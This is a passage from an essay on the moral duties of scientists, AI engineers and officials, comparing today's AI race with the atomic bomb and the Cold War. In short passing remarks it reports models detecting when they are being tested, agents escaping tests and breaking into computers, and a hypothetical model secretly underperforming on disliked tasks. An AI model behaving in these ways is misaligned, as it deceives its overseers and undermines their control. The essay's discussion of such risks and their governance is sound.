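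Hall also relied entirely on his own judgment. Suppose a hundred scientists have access to a secret, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that leaking it would help the world. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 87 percent. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". A scientist who thinks she should leak a secret, but finds that none of her equally informed and well-meaning colleagues would, should treat their restraint as evidence that she is mistaken.

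### If I don't, someone worse will

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. A laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because it treated his deepest commitments as just one more preference to weigh against everyone else's.

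Many AI researchers are in George's position. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in a post that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He wrote that his colleagues understood the risks of superintelligence but thought they had to build it themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

To see when the argument works, suppose a company needs exactly 50 engineers to build software that chooses targets for air strikes, and 60 people can do the work. The company offers a job to one of them, who thinks the software should not exist. The software's mistakes would kill 100 civilians a year with her on the team and 110 with a less careful replacement, so she would seem to save ten lives a year by accepting.

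But the company may not be able to replace her. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of the other 59 has a one in six chance of refusing, independently of the rest.

| Others who refuse | Chance | Deaths a year if she accepts | Deaths a year if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten | 47 percent | 100 | 110 |
| Exactly ten | 14 percent | 100 | 0 |
| More than ten | 39 percent | 0 | 0 |

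In this example, an engineer who is one of the few people able to design a leading model should refuse the work. On average, about 61 people would die each year if she accepted and about 52 if she refused, even though she is probably replaceable and her replacement would be worse. If 600 people could do the work, her refusal would almost certainly not stop the project, and she should accept to keep the worse replacement out. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a better excuse for an ordinary programmer than for one of the few people who can design a leading model.

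The calculation also treats everyone else's choice as fixed. If fifty engineers all dislike a project and each stays because the others will, they will build something none of them wanted. They could discover that they agree by asking one another, for instance through a petition like Szilard's. The argument is also suspiciously convenient, because it justifies keeping a well-paid job.

### Sharing in what a group does

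Even an engineer whose refusal would change nothing may be responsible for what she helps to do. The English philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later the bandits develop scruples, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. Similarly, dividing a harmful project among many engineers doesn't remove the harm.

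Christopher Kutz, an American philosopher of law, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for group acts they knowingly join, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which would have burned the city even if any one crew had stayed home. This explains Rotblat's choice better than a calculation of the difference he made. His daily work did not change between March and December 1944, but he no longer shared its purpose.

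Kutz's principle needs limits, since almost everyone contributes something to their country's wars. Catholic moral theology distinguishes *formal cooperation*, which means sharing the wrongdoer's purpose and is always wrong, from *material cooperation*, which means helping without sharing that purpose. Material cooperation may be permissible, depending on how close the help is to the wrong, how grave the wrong is and how much good the helper's work does. An engineer who tunes a model to choose targets is much closer to the killing than one who improved its general ability to read text.

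Engineers may still bear some responsibility for distant uses of their work. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's model, Claude, to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Anyone who had worked on Claude had a remote part in that campaign and can reasonably be expected to have an opinion about whether it was just. Franck and colleagues went further, writing that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that atomic weapons were too dangerous for them to keep doing so.

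### Leaving and staying

Neither leaving the Manhattan Project nor staying to object stopped the bomb in 1945. Rotblat's departure did not delay it, and he persuaded nobody because he could not explain his reasons. Franck's committee argued its case at length but did not change the decision.

Rotblat later asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave when he did. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists wanted to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and put off the question until peace came. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists weren't troubled by moral scruples at all. People who stay in order to have influence can keep postponing the moment to use it, so they should decide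 beforehand what would make them leave and tell someone they trust.

Coxon had worked on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. Giving up the money is evidence that he was sincere, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He worried that pressure to race would eventually make the company cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping to justify going faster.

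Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with the researcher who quit, but stayed at the company. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

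Both choices may be right, because the two men did different work. Pretraining makes models more capable, so when someone like Coxon leaves, the dangerous part of the project loses a skilled worker. If Hubinger left, the company would lose some of its ability to notice and reduce the danger, and it might not slow down. The case for staying is therefore much stronger for people who work on safety. But their presence can also reassure colleagues, customers and governments that the company has the problem under control. Hubinger avoided some of that by saying publicly that the company did not have it under control.

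Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, but it is harder to tell what the resignation changed. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days later, though a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had already appeared in July, and the summer's attacks by AI agents had given him separate reasons to do so. A letter with many names shows how many people agree, which one resignation cannot do, and makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out. Its signers also keep their access to the work. But signing requires little sacrifice, so employers can more easily ignore the letter.

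### Does expertise bring a duty to warn?

Franck and colleagues claimed a duty to speak, though no authority on policy, because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". A woman who finds that a bridge has collapsed has a similar duty to stop approaching cars, since she knows something the drivers don't and can warn them with little risk or effort.

Scientists may have reason to warn officials who are likely to ignore them. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) wrote to his colleagues that it was important for a large number of them to go on record, however small their chance of influencing events. He reminded them that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless, although protesters there had risked their lives. American scientists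 risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

His argument implies that the duty to speak is weaker when people have more to lose by speaking, so employers shouldn't be free to increase what they would lose. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice, and a few weeks later thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks.

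Experts are also reliable only on some subjects. Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, although historians dispute how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The scientists' training helped them with the first prediction but not the second.

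The same distinction applies to warnings about AI. Coxon says models can now detect when someone is testing them, and calls this "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders should take this seriously because he is well placed to know. Nobody has the same kind of evidence for the chance of human extinction, so Hubinger's estimate of it deserves less weight than his statement that his own team has no plan.

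Warnings can also start races. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by Szilard, telling Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped launch the American project, which continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. Anyone who warns a government about a rival therefore owes it a correction when the evidence changes. An AI researcher who has told officials that China is racing to superintelligence should be just as ready to report signs that it isn't.

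### Refusing military work

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter saying Google should stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including the software company Palantir, and Google dropped the rule on weapons in February 2025. The protest changed what Google did for almost seven years but did not stop the project.

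In 2026 a company, Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to remove two limits on the use of Claude. The limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) says the government had historically reserved the supply chain risk label for foreign adversaries.

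Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were "illegal and baseless" because the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) notes that she left the government free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

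The appeals court applied a broader law that didn't require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant any harm. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that it was enough for commanders to be unsure whether Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. One judge dissented. At the end of September both rulings stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems under the broader law but not under the one Lin had considered. Anthropic was weighing its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

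Many people think it is wrong for engineers to refuse defence work. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their success possible. Palantir profits from defence contracts, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Engineers are safe because other people are willing to fight, and it seems unfair to accept that protection while refusing to help soldiers do their job with fewer losses. Chinese engineers may have less choice, since a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

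This argument shows that engineers owe their country something, but not that they owe it every service officials request. Citizens also contribute by paying taxes, and many countries let conscripts with moral objections do other work. Anthropic was already supplying a version of Claude built for national security. It objected to two uses. One was autonomous weapons, which it rejected partly because it said current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. A supplier who believes that and says nothing would be failing in the duty to warn.

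A harder argument to answer is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so it is troubling if a company can decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

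That is a good reason to buy from someone else, as Lin accepted, but it isn't a good reason to stop a company from dealing with anyone who does business with the military. As long as the Pentagon has other suppliers, a company that states its limits in advance is declining to sell something, not overruling anyone. That would change if it were the only possible supplier. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the government kept discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel the company to provide its technology. A company that is harder to replace needs better reasons to refuse, because its refusal matters more.

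Refusing openly is also very different from sabotage. A model that secretly performed badly on tasks its makers disliked would deceive commanders and could get soldiers killed. The Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of that. A company that publishes its limits gives the government a chance to argue, plan around them or find another supplier.

### Talking to the other side's scientists

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that Einstein had signed in the last days of his life. The eleven signers wanted governments to renounce war, because a large war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), they speak as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", not as members of any nation or creed. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that Russell wanted signers from both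 the political left and right. One signer was Joliot-Curie, a communist who had refused to join Szilard's pact of secrecy in 1939.

The manifesto called for a meeting of scientists, which took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The 22 scientists who attended came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Rotblat thought the meeting was more likely than not to break up in disagreement. He says it succeeded partly because the participants, most of them physicists, knew and trusted one another's work. They attended as individuals, not as delegates, and kept the press out of their working meetings.

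Governments on both sides tried to use the Pugwash conferences. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, proposed that Pugwash send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because the congress was obviously propaganda. After the committee turned the proposal down, Topchiev took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly. As a party member, Topchiev had to make the proposal, but he knew that Pugwash would be useless as a channel if the West stopped trusting it.

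The Pugwash conferences continued when the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan interrupted official contacts. It is hard to say how much they achieved. Rotblat mentions the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere among the limited treaties they worked towards, but the fright the Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev probably mattered more.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to take on a similar role. Both work at an American government laboratory but write in a personal capacity. Their main reason is that treaties depend on technical tools that diplomats can't invent. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable tool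 can yet show whether an AI model would escalate a war or is only pretending to follow its instructions.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research on monitoring the computing power used for military AI, on how rival states' systems might cooperate, and on measuring when people are gradually losing control of military decisions. They admit that governments may not be ready for binding limits and suggest starting with measures that build confidence through openness. They also consider the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no system of inspection after decades of negotiation. Much biological research has both peaceful and military uses, and laboratories all over the world can do it. Both points are even more true of AI. They reply that such obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but doesn't show that the problem can be solved. A better defence of their proposal is that a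 few dozen researchers working on verification would cost very little compared with what governments spend on military AI.

The duty to work on arms control belongs to the AI profession as a whole, so not every researcher has to take part. The profession can meet its duty if enough members do the work and the rest help fund it and don't punish colleagues for spending time on it.

Chinese and American AI scientists already meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. The senior researchers who have taken part include the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval.

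In some ways these scientists have an easier task than the founders of Pugwash. Rotblat writes that contact with Soviet scientists was impossible under Stalin. Chinese and American AI researchers, by contrast, already know one another's work. But many leading researchers work for companies and can't discuss their best results even with friends at a competitor. Governments can also cut off contact. Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash in the 1960s and didn't return until the 1980s. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

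A private group of this kind would probably do best with a narrow technical job, defining what counts as an AI incident. Washington and Beijing have agreed to report such incidents to each other but have not defined them. Researchers who have seen agents break out of their tests know much better than trade officials what the first hour of such an event looks like, and they could draft a definition without revealing how any laboratory trains its models.

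## What do officials owe, and to whom?

An engineer can refuse military work because officials will take responsibility for the country's safety. Officials have long claimed that this responsibility entitles them to do things for their people that no private person may do. Governments lawfully lock people up, take a third of their income and kill strangers abroad, and a citizen who did any of these things would go to prison.

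### Dirty hands

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in January 1919 after Germany's defeat and revolution, the sociologist Max Weber argued that politics raises special moral problems because its decisive means is violence. He distinguished an *ethic of ultimate ends*, under which a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, from an *ethic of responsibility*, under which he answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that come about because other people are foolish or wicked. The Sermon on the Mount tells Christians not to resist evil by force, but Weber held that a politician who obeys it is responsible if evil wins.

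Weber thought a leader who uses force for a good cause still endangers his soul. The leader also can't fully control what he achieves, because he depends on followers who may want revenge or spoils. A president who backs an AI programme to protect his country similarly depends on companies that want profits.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Weber's contrast is too stark, because someone who believes that a few acts are always wrong can still care about consequences in all other cases. A more serious objection is that Weber sets no limit on what a responsible leader may do. He admired the politician who finally says "Here I stand; I can do no other", but never explained when a politician should say it.

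Walzer (1973) made this objection in *Political Action* and offered an alternative. In his main example, a politician who has always condemned torture takes office during a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within a day, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician orders his men to torture the prisoner. Walzer thinks this may be both the right decision and a crime, and calls the predicament *dirty hands*. We want a leader who will break a moral rule if he has to, but we also want him to know that he is guilty, because a leader without scruples would do it too readily.

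The philosopher Kai Nielsen called this a conceptual confusion. He argued that if torture was the lesser evil, the politician did the right thing, and although he may feel guilty, he isn't. People who share Anscombe's view also reject the paradox, but because they think he should have refused. Walzer later narrowed his claim. His 1973 examples included a candidate who makes a corrupt deal to win an important election, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to accept dirty hands only in something like a supreme emergency.

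The best reply to Nielsen is in one of Walzer's footnotes, which cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations. Nielsen's lesser-evil argument leaves out this duty. Suppose country A's sabotage of the data centre in the earlier example was justified but killed some hospital patients. A would have made the right choice but would still owe the patients' families compensation and an honest account of what it did.

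Walzer compares the politician who breaks moral rules on behalf of the state to someone who breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. But he says nobody punishes the politician. The public therefore depends heavily on what officials do before and during a decision, beginning with what they say about the danger.

### Telling the truth about the threat

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had little evidence about Soviet production, and in 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. In 1961 it had about four ready to fire. By then John Kennedy had won the presidency after warning repeatedly of a missile gap.

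President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American spy planes had found no sign of large numbers of missiles, but the flights were secret and had covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter. In January 1961, days before he left office, Eisenhower told Congress that the gap showed every sign of being a fiction. The next month Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters much the same, and the White House disowned his remarks. The administration did not publicly admit the truth until October, after it had asked Congress for more missiles.

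Kennedy could reasonably have believed in the missile gap in 1958, when official estimates supported it. He is much more to blame for being slow to correct his claim in the months after he took office, as the evidence turned against it. Officials who have frightened the public with a mistaken claim owe it a correction, just as scientists owe one to a government they have wrongly warned.

Officials sometimes defend exaggeration as a case of dirty hands, a wrong done for the public good. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that if he and his colleagues had made their points about the Soviet threat "clearer than truth", they could hardly have done otherwise, because busy citizens don't absorb qualifications. But that defense works only if the danger was real, and exaggeration makes the danger harder for others to check. Officials who repeat their own exaggerations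 may also come to believe them.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that the United States is "leading China, and all others". Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that he opposes a slowdown because he fears falling behind. He could be right on both counts if the lead is short, but then the public needs to know how short. If it is seven months, American companies could wait 90 days and still be about four months ahead, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down. An official who rejects a slowdown should give his estimate of the lead and explain why it doesn't leave enough time.

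An official who gives an estimate of a rival's strength should also say how uncertain it is. Many such estimates come from interested parties. In the 1950s, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Today, companies that sell AI warn governments that losing the race would be dangerous.

After the First World War, some Germans wanted to publish every document that put the blame on Germany. Max Weber thought one-sided disclosure would obscure the truth, and that only a thorough investigation by people with no stake in the quarrel would help. Such an investigation is already partly possible for AI. Unlike the Soviet Union with its missiles, Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so anyone can test them. Independent testers could regularly report how far those models are behind American ones, though they couldn't measure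 anything that China kept secret.

### Keeping grave decisions accountable

During the Cold War, American officials told the public that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, discovered in about 1959 that this wasn't true. As a RAND analyst studying how American forces in the Pacific would receive their orders, he learned that Eisenhower had authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington in a crisis, and that the Pacific commander had passed similar authority to officers below him. Atmospheric conditions interrupted radio contact with Washington for part of most days.

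Ellsberg described these arrangements in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). An officer at one airbase in South Korea told him that if his pilots took off during an alert and one headed for his target without orders, the others would probably follow. Documents the government released from the 1990s onwards confirmed that Eisenhower had delegated authority to commanders, a policy that Kennedy and Johnson kept.

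Delegating some authority to retaliate made sense, because otherwise a single bomb on Washington might have prevented any retaliation. Soviet engineers later tried to solve the same problem with Perimeter. But the secrecy is hard to defend, because telling the Soviet Union that commanders could retaliate would have strengthened deterrence. Because the policy was also kept from Americans, Congress couldn't ask how many officers had the authority, or what would happen when a radio failed.

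With AI, the government doesn't have to delegate grave decisions, because companies already make them. Companies decide whether to train a more dangerous model and when an agent can use the open internet. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page statement about these decisions, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four things that each company should do:

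1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Hire an independent auditor to check them too.
4. Give a committee of independent directors the job of reading the reports and overseeing the controls.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Supporters can argue that the companies know far more about their systems than officials do, that legislation takes years, and that the text leaves room for Congress to make the steps compulsory. In NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, including in safety. His colleague Robin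 Jia is sceptical about relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies gives the most useful criticism of the accord. By law, those agreements had to be effective, and officials had to be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. The accord's signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies can define safety for themselves and face no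 consequences if they fall short. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that the companies don't have to publish their audit results.

Outside auditors and board committees are good ideas but don't work well alone. The energy company Enron had both before it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress responded the next year by making executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison for those who knowingly certified false ones, and by creating a public body to inspect auditors. AI companies have no equivalent under the accord, and a moral obligation does the public little good if people can't find out whether the companies have met it.

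The government has also kept its own rules secret. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported complaints from developers who couldn't see the rules. The next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing the most powerful models. It argues that Congress needs to see the framework while writing AI laws, and that the public must be able to oversee the reviews. The administration might have reason to hide the exact tests, since a company could train its models to pass them. It has much less reason to hide who makes the decisions and what would lead them to stop a release.

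### Seeking agreed limits

Early in 1946 Acheson, then a senior official at the State Department, led a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired its expert advisers, and Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would be allowed to use atomic energy only in ways that weren't dangerous.

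The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. If no country were allowed to own such a plant, owning one would be proof of cheating. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. Any government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others, who would have perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb.

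Truman asked Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He wanted violators to be punished without fail, and no member of the Security Council to be able to veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union answered that the United States should destroy its bombs first, and it refused to give up the veto. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked it in the Security Council.

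Baruch's changes probably didn't decide the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners run mines and factories in his country under any plan. But Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its work while the United States, the only country with the bomb, kept it. Few American officials would have accepted that if the Soviet Union had been ahead. Officials can't guarantee an agreement, but they can offer terms they would consider fair in the other side's position.

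The countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accepted a similarly unequal bargain. They gave up the weapons at once, while Article VI commits the nuclear powers only "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that this included a duty to conclude the negotiations. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, so the nuclear powers have partly kept their promise. But the promise had no deadline, and they have never negotiated together on giving up the rest. In this they have failed to meet both the treaty and Nye's fifth maxim.

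Several groups have proposed international limits on AI. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The next month the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used to train any model at about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Owners would also have to register all but small groups of advanced chips.

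The draft treaty resembles the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in that an unregistered cluster of chips would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it. It also avoids one of Baruch's difficulties, since both countries would stop at the same time and neither yet has a superintelligence to give up. An equal limit requires the leading country to give up more, so China might find this treaty easier to accept than the Soviet Union found Baruch's plan, and Washington would find it harder. Everyone would also lose a great deal, because the treaty would stop most progress in general-purpose AI, including progress that could help medicine.

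Eoin McNamara points out that governments took about 25 years after the first atomic bombs to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. By then five countries had the bomb. If superintelligence is only a few years away, officials need to start negotiating before they know exactly which systems are dangerous. A first agreement could be much looser than the draft treaty, as long as it made AI chips easier to count. Washington and Beijing have not announced any negotiations on limits.

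### People outside the rivalry

In 1985 Lackey complained that the nuclear powers were imposing a risk on countries that had never agreed to it. In July 2017 the governments of those countries made the same complaint when they adopted a treaty that bans using, possessing or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The vote was 122 to 1, with the nuclear powers absent. The governments argued that the effects of a nuclear war would cross borders and harm later generations, so the weapons couldn't concern only the states that owned them. South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them, has joined the treaty, and so has Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of its weapons.

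The United States, Britain and France replied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons ignored the dangers that make deterrence necessary, and said they would never join. The treaty hasn't removed a single warhead, but it makes it harder for the nuclear powers to claim that other countries accept the risk in return for peace. Countries that object to the risk have also had little success in court. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear states in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament. The International Court of Justice dismissed its three remaining cases in 2016 without ruling on their merits.

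Other states already have a forum on AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue open to every member state, with the first meeting planned for July 2026 in Geneva. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can report on risks but can't restrict what anyone does.

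Many of these governments want access to AI at least as much as protection from it, and have asked for computers and training. They are therefore unlikely to support a ban as broad as the nuclear one, and a country that wants chips from Washington or free models from Beijing has reason not to criticise either. But these governments bear the risk of an accident without any chance of winning, so their interests differ from the rivals'. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

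Future people can't take part in international negotiations. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies make decisions and recommend changes. The bodies have to respond publicly, but the commissioner can't overrule them. A similar office for AI could examine whether a later government would be able to undo a decision, which matters more to future people than whether the decision gives the current government a lead.

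### An official's duty to his own citizens

Foreign policy realists reply that officials have no authority to sacrifice their country's interests for the sake of humanity. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, argued in a 1985 essay that a government is an agent whose first duty is to the interests of the society it represents. A trustee can't give away his client's money as he could his own. On this view, a president who slowed American AI for the sake of people in Brazil would betray the voters who elected him.

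The Trump administration takes a similar position. Its officials say that American leadership in AI will bring growth and military strength, that rules written out of fear would stifle the technology, and that voters should judge the results. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration's strongest argument is that many members of any global body would be dictatorships, which could use safety rules to restrict speech. Americans would also have no way to vote such a body out.

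Beijing says that AI should be a global public good, that every country has an equal right to develop it, and that the United Nations should be the main place for writing its rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He had American export controls partly in mind. China's vote for the scientific panel was consistent with this position.

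Kennan was right that officials should put their own citizens first, but that duty doesn't determine what they may do to everyone else. A lawyer must also put her client first, and she still may not bribe a witness. A government may fund its own hospitals before foreign ones, but it needs a much stronger reason to expose foreigners to a risk of death. Putting citizens first also doesn't require an AI race, because an AI that escaped control would kill Americans as well. Kennan opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and later called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons because he thought the arms race endangered the United States.

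China's position is easier to hold while it is behind. It has about 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have several thousand each, and in August 2025 Beijing said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect it to join them in disarmament talks. In Shenzhen it promised only talks on reducing risks. China would do more to show that it means what it says about AI if its companies promptly told foreign governments when one of their agents broke into somebody else's computers. It could start without Washington's agreement.
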